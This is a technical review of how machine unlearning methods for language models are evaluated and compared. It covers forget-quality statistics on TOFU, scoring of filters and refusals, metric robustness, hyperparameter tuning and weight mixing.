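Here $z_0$ is a token's logit in the original model, $z_+$ is its logit after the extra training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the right answer is "florist" and the extra training raises its logit from 8 to 11. With $\alpha=2$, the teacher lowers it to 2. If the logit of "chef" did not rise, the teacher leaves it unchanged. The original model is then trained to imitate the teacher on the forget set.

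On TOFU's 10% split, RKLD was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality without retain data. With five passes for each stage, it would require about 3.2 million $N$ of compute in the worked example, a third more than gradient difference. The extra compute may be worthwhile for someone who has the weights but no suitable retain set.

### Repeated requests and deleted forget sets

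Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer may have to run unlearning on the same model repeatedly. Each run can damage more of the knowledge the model should retain, and training for a later request can bring back information the model had unlearned.

Peleg and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B forget four topics one after another. At the end, the model still revealed 38% of the forget facts under test questions with gradient difference, 29% with NPO and 3% with JensUn++. Gradient difference and NPO had left far less after forgetting the Challenger disaster alone (4% and 12%), but the other topics may be harder to forget. *BLADE* handled four successive requests on MUSE's news articles with almost no change in its combined score. The score of PDU, another method that limits the loss of retained knowledge, fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after the second request.

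Processing many requests together avoids some of these repeated runs, but the developer has to keep the data while waiting. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, object that this leaves people exposed to data breaches after they have asked for deletion. Their method, RELOAD, is meant to let the developer delete the data at once:

1. At the end of the original training, store the gradient of the total loss on all the data.
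2. After a deletion request, compute the gradient on the retain set and subtract it from the stored one. If both are sums over examples, the difference is the gradient on the forget set.
3. Take one gradient ascent step with this difference.
4. Reset the weights that seem most specific to the forget set.
5. Fine-tune the model on retain data to repair the damage.

The stored gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model. Each round of unlearning also needs a new gradient, because a gradient applies only to the weights at which the developer computed it.

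On TOFU's 1% split, RELOAD reached a forget quality of 0.40 and raised utility by 0.07 over the original model. NPO with a retain loss reached 0.58 but lowered utility by 0.14. The RELOAD run on Llama-2-7B took eight minutes on one GPU. On the 5% and 10% splits, RELOAD made the model forget the authors but could not restore its utility. Newatia and colleagues suspect that the repair needs at least as many retain examples as there are prompts about the people to forget, and their hardware allowed only 195 retain examples. Only the 1% split, with 40 forget questions, met that condition, so these prompts appear to be the forget questions themselves. If so, the version for language models still needs part of the data that RELOAD was designed to do without.

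## Which scores can be applied to which method

Comparing a filter with gradient ascent requires a score that means the same thing for both. Researchers designed most of the common scores for models with changed weights. A low score may mean that the model has forgotten the answer, refuses to give it, or can no longer write a sentence. The table shows how each score treats a prompt, a filter that returns a fixed refusal, a model trained to refuse, and a model that outputs gibberish after training.

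| Score | Prompt | Filter | Refusing model | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Works | Refusal counts as complete forgetting | Refusal counts as complete forgetting | Counts as complete forgetting |
| Answer probability | Works if the tester includes the prompt | Zero or unchanged, depending on where the tester measures | Can stay high | Close to zero |
| Truth ratio | Works | Undefined or unchanged | Hardly changes | Can look like the retrained model's |
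| Forget quality | Works | Undefined, or very low | Usually low | Can be high |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Works | Works for input filters only | Depends on how the tester counts refusals | About 25%, the usual target |
| Membership test | Works if the tester can see probabilities | The refusal itself can give membership away | The refusal itself can give membership away | Overshoots the retrained model |
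| Language model as judge | Works | Depends on the instructions to the judge | Depends on the instructions to the judge | Works if the judge also rates fluency |

### Text overlap and answer probability

ROUGE needs only the text of the reply, so a tester can compute it for any method, but the score is hard to interpret. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, while a blanket refusal brings ROUGE close to zero. On TOFU, the retrained model reproduces about 40% of the wording of the forget answers. A tester who treats lower overlap as better will therefore rank a filter, a refusing model and a gibberish model above the retrained model they should imitate. Measuring the distance from the retrained model's score avoids this, but Yoon and colleagues found that several papers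 use TOFU without its retrained model. MUSE also has a retrained model, but lower overlap still counts as better on its two memorisation scores.

Overlap also misses paraphrased leaks. For example, a model that describes Carmen Montenegro's novels as set in past centuries has revealed her genre without using the words "historical fiction".

Answer probability can be measured as usual for a prompt if the tester puts the same prefix before the question. With a filter, the score depends on whether the tester measures the model or the whole system, because the model still gives the right answer its old probability while the system gives it zero. A refusing model can also keep a high length-adjusted probability for the right answer, as the TOFU results for refusal training suggested.

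### The truth ratio behind a filter

The truth ratio divides the probability of wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. In TOFU's example, the paraphrase reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers has "Romance" at the end instead. A keyword filter on the output blocks both sentences because both contain her name. The system can never produce either of them, so

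$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{0}{0}$$

if the other wrong answers contain the name as well. If one of them doesn't, the numerator is positive but the denominator is still zero. Thaker and colleagues found that most of TOFU's paraphrased answers contain the author's name, so this happens throughout the forget set. Without truth ratios, the tester can't compute forget quality either.

One proposal is to ask the system to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and estimate a probability from its choices. This could work for a filter that checks only answers, but one that also checks questions would block the question. The tester could instead measure the model behind the filter. The ratio is then well defined, but it equals the original model's, so it doesn't reflect the filter's effect.

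Methods that steer the model instead of blocking its output don't have this problem. *Nullify* (2026) changes only the model's activations as it runs. Its truth ratios on the forget set centre on 0.86 and 0.87 for TOFU's 5% and 10% splits, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for the retrained models. Forget quality is 0.96 and 0.58, so a method can pass the test without changing any weights. Nullify's sample replies to forget questions are abstentions, which a retrained model would not necessarily give, but the test does not score the replies.

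### Forget quality and the number of questions

Forget quality is a p-value, and p-values depend on sample size. With $n$ forget questions for each model, the approximate formula simplifies to

$$p = 2\exp\left(-nD^2\right)$$

where $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The number of questions sits in the exponent, so the same gap gives very different results on TOFU's three splits. The table uses the exact test, which gives slightly lower values than the formula when there are few questions.

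| Forget questions | Forget quality at a gap of 0.15 | Largest gap that still passes 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (1% split) | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 200 (5% split) | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| 400 (10% split) | 0.0002 | 0.095 |

A method with a gap of 0.15 looks almost perfect on the smallest split and fails badly on the largest.

This effect of sample size appears in published results. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports forget quality on a logarithmic scale for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Converted back (assuming base-10 logarithms), gradient ascent scores 0.58 on the 1% split and 0.002 on the 10% split. The corresponding gaps are 0.175 and 0.13, so gradient ascent came closer to the retrained model on the 10% split, where it failed. The model before unlearning also has a larger gap on the 1% split than on the 10% split (about 0.43 against 0.35), but its forget quality is 0.001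 on the 1% split and about 10⁻²¹ on the 10% split. The paper then averages the logarithms over the three splits, which lets the largest split dominate. Nullify's fall from 0.96 to 0.58 is also mostly an effect of sample size, since the corresponding gaps are about 0.050 and 0.055.

Forget quality scores from splits of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Reporting the gap along with the number of questions would help, but small samples also inflate the gap. Two sets of 40 truth ratios drawn from the same distribution have an average gap of about 0.18, and two sets of 400 have one of about 0.06. A fair comparison uses the same questions, or at least the same number of them, for every method.

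A pass on the 1% split is also weak evidence of removal, because the test can miss a large difference when it has only 40 questions. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats any p-value of 0.05 or more as a sign that the unlearned model closely follows the retrained one. It justifies this threshold by citing TOFU's 4,000 examples, but forget quality normally uses only the forget questions, at most 400 of them. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for models that process text and images, found that the p-value does not always change with the actual difference between models. It instead uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

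### Multiple-choice accuracy

Prompts and input filters both work on multiple-choice questions, but an output filter can't identify the subject when the answer is a single letter. Accuracy also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a system refuses 80 of 100 four-choice questions and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy is 15% if refusals count as wrong, 35% if each gets the 25% credit expected from a random guess, and 75% if the tester leaves them out. A tester who picks the most probable of the four letters never sees the refusals. Papers need to report which rule they use, because it can change the score more than the choice of method does.

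Gibberish is harder to spot in multiple-choice tests. If the right answers are spread evenly, a ruined model that always picks A scores about 25%, which counts as successful unlearning on WMDP. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), moving the right answer to a different position raised the results for gradient ascent and gradient difference to 100. A model that always picks the same position would produce this jump.

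### Membership tests

Most membership tests need the model's probabilities, so a tester who receives only text from a filtered system can't run them. But an attacker may still be able to identify the forgotten authors by asking about them, if the system gives a fixed refusal for each one but guesses about authors who weren't in its training data.

Gibberish fails in the opposite direction from the original model. The forget examples become less likely than unseen text, which pushes the usual test score below 0.5, as happened with GUARD-IT. A tester who only wants a low score would call this a success. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, adapt a formula from MUSE that penalises a departure in either direction:

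$$s = 1-\min\left(\frac{|A_U-A_R|}{A_R},\,1\right)$$

Here $A_U$ and $A_R$ are the test scores of the unlearned and retrained models. If the retrained model scores 0.5, unlearned models that score 0.9 and 0.1 both get a value of 0.2.

Including membership tests can greatly change how methods rank. Gradient difference came first of eight methods when Dorna and colleagues ranked them by memorisation and utility. After they added membership tests, it came last with a combined score of 0.009, and SimNPO came first with 0.53.

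### Language models as judges

A judge reads the reply, so it can recognise both gibberish and a paraphrased leak. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rates replies to 200 TOFU forget questions for naturalness and for how far their meaning is from the true answer. Separate ratings help because gibberish would score well on distance but badly on naturalness.

A polite refusal can do well on both scores. Unless the judge also sees the retrained model's answer, it has no basis for ranking a plausible guess above a refusal, so its instructions implicitly decide which scores higher. The scores then measure how well a method suppresses information.

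Using several judges guards against the quirks of one model. *GRACE* (2026) compared three judges from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families and found strong agreement on five of its six rating scales. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since all three follow the same instructions.

### Testing the scores themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 scores on 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They trained thirty versions on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, presented as the original questions, as paraphrases or as biographies. They trained the other thirty on the retain set alone, or on the retain set with wrong answers or with biographies of celebrities. A score is faithful if it is higher for models trained on the facts. They measured faithfulness as the chance that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model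 that was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

They then measured robustness on about 400 unlearned models, using two interventions:

- **Relearning.** They trained each model on the forget set for one pass. If the score rises faster than it does for a retrained model, the knowledge was probably still there and the score had missed it. With rises of $\Delta_U$ for the unlearned model and $\Delta_R$ for the retrained one, robustness is $\min(\Delta_R/\Delta_U, 1)$.
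- **Quantization.** They compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which adds no knowledge. Robustness is the score before compression divided by the score after it, again with a maximum of 1.

The robustness figure is the harmonic mean of the two results, and the overall figure is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The last column of the table shows a retest by Lee and colleagues on 150 unlearned models.

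| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall | Overall in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Probability of the exact answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
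| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength came out best. It measures how little of the right answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. This score suits models that refuse, because a model that refuses the bare question but completes the same answer after one token would score close to zero on ROUGE and 0.95 on extraction strength. Exact memorisation came second. It is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the correct tokens before them.

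Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had already made the same choice using a different method in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They checked whether five scores still ranked models the same way after jailbreaks, relearning and two other attacks. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall, and ROUGE was the least reliable under relearning.

The truth ratio was the most faithful score but did badly under relearning (0.43). It did even worse when Lee and colleagues retested it (0.23) with a rule that also penalises unlearned models for changing less than the retrained one. If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.1, Dorna and colleagues' rule gives full marks, while Lee and colleagues' rule gives $1-0.1/0.3$, or 0.67.

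All the unlearned models in these results came from methods that change weights, so the ranking doesn't cover prompts or filters. Dorna and colleagues also left out models that had lost more than a fifth of their utility, which removed most of the collapsed ones. The ranking did not carry over when *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on a model that processes images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first there, followed by ROUGE and then the truth ratio.

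Even a good forgetting score has to be compared with a target, which here is the retrained model's score. Dorna and colleagues combined four of the best scores into a single measure of forgetting, on which the retrained model scores 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97 and refusal training 0.08, so the first made the model forget far too much and the second hardly anything. SimNPO scored 0.32, almost exactly on target, but a reader who assumes that higher is better would rank it well below gradient difference.

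### Harmless changes to the questions

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluate methods with separate forget and retain questions, and that TOFU and WMDP account for 31% of the evaluations. This design favours any method that can tell forget questions from retain questions. On TOFU, a keyword filter applied to both questions and answers refused every forget question on the two smaller splits and 99.7% on the largest, without refusing any retain questions.

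They then put a forget question and a retain question into the same prompt. The retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author and answered the other question correctly. In their printed example, the refusal-trained model refused both questions, while ECO, which corrupts the embeddings of forbidden questions, answered both. Over the whole 10% split, the refusal-trained model and ECO did much worse on retain questions in these pairs than on the same questions asked alone, mostly because they refused both questions. Gradient ascent, which had looked weaker on ordinary retain questions, was hardly affected.

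One test used the MMLU questions that WMDP uses to check retained knowledge, but replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology texts used for unlearning. It excluded questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The change should make a question easier, if anything, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. With RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse.

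The same change in wording did not harm the original model, so the unlearned model's fragility came from unlearning itself, not from a sensitivity to wording that all language models share. The standard retain score had not shown this fragility.

Results can also depend on the form of the question. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested a model that takes images as well as text. After RMU, the model's accuracy on classification questions about the forgotten subjects was 4.5% when the question showed a picture and 74% when it used only text. They also found that scores on the examples used for unlearning can look better than scores on new examples of the same subjects. The form of the question matters even more for methods that include a classifier. The accuracy of ECO's early WMDP classifier fell to 37% when Thaker and colleagues removed the introductory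 line it had relied on.

### Changed weights or changed behaviour

Some researchers want scores to reward removing the data's influence, and others think it is enough to change what users see. The best argument for the stricter view is an example from Yoon and colleagues. A company trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematical problems, without permission, and later has to unlearn them. A filter that blocks those problems would pass a test based on the forget set, but the model would keep any general skill in mathematics it gained from the solutions. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, the model may keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

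Thaker and colleagues make the best case for judging methods by the model's behaviour. They consider users who see only a hosted model's answers. If a filter and a training run protect the data equally well from these users, a score that ranks the training run higher rewards the technique rather than the protection. They add that most benchmarks test only outputs. Researchers who believe that changing the weights is better should therefore develop a score that measures the weights.

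Lee and colleagues have since come close to this with the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They copy the unlearned model's internal states into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the right answer. They then compare this drop with the drop from the retrained model's states. If the retrained states lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned states lower it by 0.5, the layer scores 0.25. UDS reached 0.95 overall in their retest, ahead of extraction strength. A filter around the original model would score 0, since it leaves the internal states unchanged. UDS requires the weights and a retrained model, so it suits a developer's experiments better than an outside audit.

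A change in weights is weak evidence of unlearning on its own, because gradient ascent can change them drastically and leave a model that produces only gibberish. Xu and colleagues also write that a change in parameters does not establish success. Yoon and colleagues' definition allows the tester to measure closeness to the retrained model in behaviour. By that standard, a filter that imitated the retrained model on every possible question would count as unlearning, although they classify filters as something else. The two sides differ mostly on whether the tester may remove the filter.

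Which scores apply to a method depends on who might try to recover the data. Thaker and colleagues ask researchers to state whether this person can download the weights, see probabilities or only text, ask hostile questions, or use an older copy of the model. If the model is hosted and returns only text, testers can reasonably score every family of methods by comparing the model's replies with those of the retrained model. If the weights are public, testers should score the model without its prompt or filter, and neither method then shows any forgetting. For the hosted case, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* scores prompts and weight changes on the same model, first with ordinary questions and then with hostile ones.

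Thaker and colleagues also recommend calling the suppression of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment", and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of specific training data. Yoon and colleagues propose a similar division. Under either proposal, WMDP would no longer count as an unlearning benchmark, and most results for prompts and filters would belong in a separate table.

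## Tuning the methods and choosing where to compare them

The same method produces a different model at each setting. Gradient difference with a high learning rate may erase everything about Carmen Montenegro and half of the model's information about other authors, while a low rate may change almost nothing. Each setting gives an operating point, which is a balance between forgetting and retention. Most published comparisons show one operating point per method, so the ranking depends on how the researchers chose those points.

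### Shared settings and different losses

Many comparisons train every method with the same learning rate and number of epochs (passes over the forget set). This favours losses whose gradients happen to suit those settings.

With gradient ascent, the gradient is small while the answer is well memorised and grows as the answer becomes less likely. With refusal training, the gradient starts large, because the model gives the refusal almost no probability, and shrinks as the model learns to refuse. A run that is long enough for one loss can therefore be far too long for another.

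The AdamW optimiser evens out part of this difference, so multiplying a whole loss by ten has almost no effect. But it can't correct the balance between two terms of the same loss. Only SimNPO divides by answer length, so on a 20-token answer NPO's forget term starts about twenty times as strong as SimNPO's, and the same retain weight would affect the two losses very differently. Wang and colleagues had earlier picked extraction strength as the most reliable score. After a search on TOFU, they recommended retain weights of 2 for gradient difference, 10 for KL minimisation and 20 for NPO.

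In October 2026, Chew and colleagues showed how much a shared learning rate can matter. They compared nine methods for making two image-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. On LLaVA, RMU was clearly the best method at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but KL minimisation was the best by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

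They then tuned each method separately. The table gives the learning rates they selected. Its last column is the average score on retain questions minus the average score on forget questions, calculated from their test results for LLaVA. The original model's difference is −4.

| | Best rate, LLaVA | Best rate, Qwen | Retain minus forget, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
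| NPO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 61 |
| KL minimisation | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| RMU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 18 |
| Refusal training | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 34 |

On LLaVA, refusal training worked best at 200 times the learning rate of gradient ascent. This is consistent with their losses, since refusal training's loss has a minimum and gradient ascent's does not, and large steps are safer when there is a minimum. On Qwen's fruit questions, refusal training worked only at the highest of four learning rates. The other three left the forget score almost unchanged after eight epochs.

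Chew and colleagues plotted every setting they had tried on LLaVA, and many damaged retained knowledge as much as the forget set. The search made the strongest methods much more selective, but models unlearned with the tuned versions of gradient ascent and NPO still answered forget and retain questions about equally well.

The search for learning rates was also too narrow. For 12 of the 16 combinations of model and method with a learning rate to tune, the best rate was the highest or lowest that Chew and colleagues tried, so a better one may lie outside the range. KL minimisation came third on LLaVA but seventh on Qwen, where it made the model forget almost nothing. The highest rate tried on Qwen was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is lower than the rate that worked on LLaVA, so the poor result may be due more to the range than to the method.

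Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that the best settings for one model or dataset often failed on another. Chew and colleagues also found that, under identical NPO settings, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. A number of epochs chosen on TOFU's invented authors may therefore be too low for real authors.

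### Three ways to compare methods with a trade-off

The table below gives the operating points of two invented methods, A and B. Both columns run from 0 to 1, and a good method has a high value in the first and a low value in the second.

| | Knowledge of the retain set | Knowledge of the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Method A | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.35 |

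A forgets more and B retains more. One way to decide between them is to combine the two numbers into a single score and give each method its best setting. Chew and colleagues subtract the second number from the first, which favours A (0.50 against 0.45). Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead measure the distance from a perfect result with their Deviation Score,

$$DS = 100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$$

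where $F$ and $R$ are the shares of the reference wording that the model reproduces on the forget and retain sets. Lower is better. If the table's values are used for $F$ and $R$, A scores 45 and B scores 40, so B wins. The choice of formula settles the ranking.

The formula can also rank a worse model above a better one. TOFU's retrained model, with 40% overlap on the forget answers and perfect retention, would get a Deviation Score of 40, where lower is better. A model that refuses every forget question and keeps only 80% of the retain answers would score 20. Yang and colleagues report the root mean square of an erasing score and a retention score, each out of 10. A model with perfect erasing and no retention would get 7.1 on this measure. On Llama-3.2-3B, the original model and gradient difference after seven tuning runs both scored 5.6.

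Another way is to compare frontiers. A method's frontier connects the results of those settings that none of its other settings beat on both forgetting and retention. If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, the first method is better whatever balance the user wants. Frontiers often cross, and then the better method depends on how much retention the user needs.

Shkabrii and colleagues reduce each frontier to the area under it. They rescale forgetting so that the original model is at 0 and the target at 1, where the target is the retrained model or a known value such as 25% accuracy on WMDP. They measure utility as a fraction of the original model's and cap both axes at 1. The cap on utility prevents methods from scoring higher by learning the retain answers better than the original model did, as NPO had done on TOFU. The area is 1 if a method reaches the target without losing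 any utility. But the area also counts operating points that nobody would use, such as those with half of the original utility, so a developer who can accept losing only 5% should look at the part of the frontier above 95% utility instead.

The remaining option is to fix retention at the same level for every method and compare only forgetting. This suits a developer who knows how much damage is acceptable, but it requires a way to adjust every method to reach that level of retention.

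### Mixing weights until retention matches

Wang and colleagues do this by averaging the weights of the original and the unlearned model:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_u$ the unlearned weights, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Their calibration has five steps:

1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on the retain set.
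2. Decide what share $\tau$ of it every method must keep. They use 90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5.
3. Mix the weights with $\alpha = 0.5$ and measure retention again.
4. If retention is high enough, try a larger $\alpha$, otherwise a smaller one. Halve the remaining interval each time to approach the largest $\alpha$ that passes.
5. Measure extraction strength on the forget set at that $\alpha$. The method with the lowest value wins.

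In the invented example, 90% of the original retention is 0.81. Assume that both scores change linearly with $\alpha$. Method A loses 0.35 of retention between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, but the limit allows a loss of only 0.09, so $\alpha = 0.09/0.35 = 0.26$. Its forget score is then 0.90 − 0.26 × 0.85 = 0.68. Method B loses only 0.10 over the same range, so $\alpha = 0.9$, and its forget score is 0.90 − 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.41. B now produces far more forgetting than A, although A scored better on the simple difference. A user who accepts retention below about 0.67 would still get more forgetting from A.

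Rankings changed in the real experiment too. The table shows extraction strength on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives the value on retained data, then on the forget set. The original model scores 0.83 and 0.77.

| | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.40 |
| KL minimisation | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
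| NPO | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.72 / 0.11 |

Before mixing, NPO forgets the least of the four methods, and the other three tie for first. After mixing, KL minimisation and NPO lead, and gradient ascent comes last. Gradient ascent had destroyed the model, and a mixture that restores the retained answers also restores most of the forgotten ones. Gradient difference ended at 0.34 and refusal training at 0.55, both better than gradient ascent.

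Wang and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to illustrate that NPO is better overall than gradient ascent, but their full results are less clear. Across two models and three splits, gradient ascent forgot the exact answers better than NPO in three of the six cases. When they used paraphrased answers, NPO did better in five of the six, which supports their view that some of gradient ascent's good results come from overfitting to the training wording.

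They also write that the ranking does not depend on $\tau$, but in their own figures for Llama-2-7B it does. Gradient ascent ranks third of six methods when the models must keep 40% or 60% of the original retention, and last when they must keep 90%. At 40%, NPO retained 0.54 while the others retained between 0.31 and 0.35. Mixing can only move a model back towards the original, so when a method retains more than required, mixing can't exchange the excess for more forgetting.

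Even at 90%, retention is only roughly equal across methods. The threshold for Llama is 0.745, but KL minimisation, NPO and RMU ended below it and gradient ascent ended above it. The three methods may have missed the threshold because the published algorithm returns the last mixture it tried, even if that mixture failed. Returning the best mixture that passed would fix this.

Mixing also changes what the experiment compares, since the mixed model is not the one the method produced. This matters less if developers can mix models too, as Yang and colleagues suggest they should. Their procedure trains two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed, then searches for a good mixture of these two and the original. On TOFU, it improved the combined score of all seven methods on all six models. The score has the flaw described above, but mixing also changed the rankings substantially.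 NPO beat gradient difference on three of the six models after ordinary tuning, but lost to it on all six after mixing.

### Replacing weight mixing for prompts and filters

A prompt or a filter leaves the weights unchanged, so $\theta_u = \theta_0$ and every mixture of the two is the original model. To compare these methods at equal retention, the researcher has to vary something other than the mixing proportion.

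For a filter that outputs a probability, the natural setting to tune is the threshold. Suppose the model answers 90% of retain questions correctly and must still answer at least 81% correctly with the filter. At a threshold of 0.5, a hypothetical filter blocks 92% of forget questions and 2% of retain questions, which leaves 88% of retain questions answered correctly. At 0.2, it blocks 99% of forget questions and 12% of retain questions, which leaves 79%. The best threshold lies between the two, and the researcher can find it by halving the interval, as with $\alpha$. For ECO, the researcher can also vary the strength of the noise. The threshold changes which questions are affected, while the noise changes how much the model reveals after a question is flagged.

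Prompts are harder to adjust. A researcher can change the number of correct examples in ICUL or the strictness of an instruction, but these changes give only a few operating points and may not move retention steadily in one direction. A keyword filter has one operating point for a given list of names. The researcher can instead leave the prompt or filter unchanged and mix the weights of the other methods until their retention matches. This works if the other methods retain less than the prompt or filter before mixing.

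### How much searching each method gets

A larger search finds a better score on average, even if the settings make no difference. If every run of a method has the same expected score and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 4 runs will average 0.05 above the expected score and the best of 40 will average 0.11 above it, so a new method with 40 trials would on average beat an identical baseline with 4.

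Chew and colleagues tried four settings for some methods and six for others. They chose the method-specific settings at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and then varied the rate. SCRUB trains the model to match a frozen copy on the retain set and depart from it on the forget set. Its selected learning rate was ten times higher, so the other setting, chosen at the lower rate, may no longer have been the best.

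For most of their benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues widened each method's range until the runs covered everything from almost no change to the full target, without fixing the number of runs. This avoids ranges that are too narrow, but it can give methods with more settings more chances at a good result. For example, they tuned NPO's retain weight on WMDP but not gradient difference's. On one benchmark, they gave each method nine runs. They tried nine learning rates for gradient ascent, which has no other setting to tune, and three learning rates combined with three values of another setting for each of the other methods.

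Methods given the same number of runs can use different amounts of compute. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, seven runs took 1.3 GPU-hours with gradient difference and 2.4 with NPO. A paper should state whether it holds the number of runs or the compute equal across methods.

Researchers rarely search as thoroughly for a good prompt. Thaker and colleagues' Harry Potter test, for example, used the same instruction for all five models, and none of the three searches from 2026 includes a prompt or a filter. Testing a prompt requires no training. Yang and colleagues needed 2.7 minutes to compute all their scores for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the time needed for seven runs of gradient difference would be enough to test about 28 wordings of an instruction, or somewhat fewer if the wordings are long.

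### Choosing a setting without looking at the test

As elsewhere in machine learning, researchers should choose settings on different questions from those they use to report results. Wang and colleagues appear not to do this, because the values in their tuning tables reappear unchanged as final results. Chew and colleagues keep the test questions out of the selection but choose settings by scores on the training examples, which favours methods that overfit to those examples. They explain that they had only five training images per concept, too few to set some aside. On TOFU, a researcher could tune on one set of paraphrased questions and test on another, or tune on one group of authors and test on another. The second option is closer to real use, where a developer may have to handle a new request with settings chosen for an earlier one.

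The training loss is a poor guide to the best setting. On TOFU's 10% split, Yang and colleagues found that the loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. They recommend extraction strength as a faster substitute for the full set of scores, since it took about 3 seconds to compute on the smallest model, compared with 2.7 minutes for the full set. It correlated strongly with their overall score, but part of the correlation arises because extraction strength is one component of both the erasing and the retention score.

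How much time a surrogate saves depends on the experiment. Yang and colleagues conclude that training takes far longer than evaluation, and report 10.5 minutes for one run of gradient difference. Shkabrii and colleagues used the same method, model size and TOFU split, but training took 31 seconds and evaluation took 3 minutes. When training runs are this short, evaluation takes up most of the search time.

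Chance also affects which setting scores best. Wang and colleagues' tuning tables for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split include NPO with the same two settings twice, and its forget score after calibration was 0.50 in one table and 0.61 in the other. This gap is about seven times the one between KL minimisation and NPO in the comparison above, so those two methods are effectively tied. Chew and colleagues and Shkabrii and colleagues each used a single seed for their searches. Repeating every run would take a lot of compute, but rerunning only the selected settings with new seeds would take little.

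Researchers also have to decide when to stop each run. With KL minimisation on the 5% split, Wang and colleagues measured a calibrated forget score of 0.005 after three epochs and 0.095 after five. Chew and colleagues kept the best epoch for each of their four subjects, while Shkabrii and colleagues mostly used the final model. Using only the final model penalises losses that keep changing the model as training continues, and choosing among eight checkpoints amounts to eight trials. Either rule can be fair if researchers apply it to every method and count the checkpoints as part of the search.

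### What the 2026 protocols cost

Shkabrii and colleagues ran the largest of these searches, with about 2,400 settings and roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 50 minutes per setting. The search covered eight benchmarks and seven methods, including their own, PINT. PINT trains the model so that its internal representation of a text reveals as little as possible about the next forgotten token. Its average area under the frontier was 0.95, and no baseline exceeded 0.90.

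The size of the search makes this result more convincing than a comparison of single checkpoints, but the result still depends on how forgetting is scored. On MUSE's news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as badly as the retrained model. When forgetting was scored by verbatim reproduction instead, PINT still had 91% of its utility when it reached the retrained model's level, and gradient ascent had 83%.

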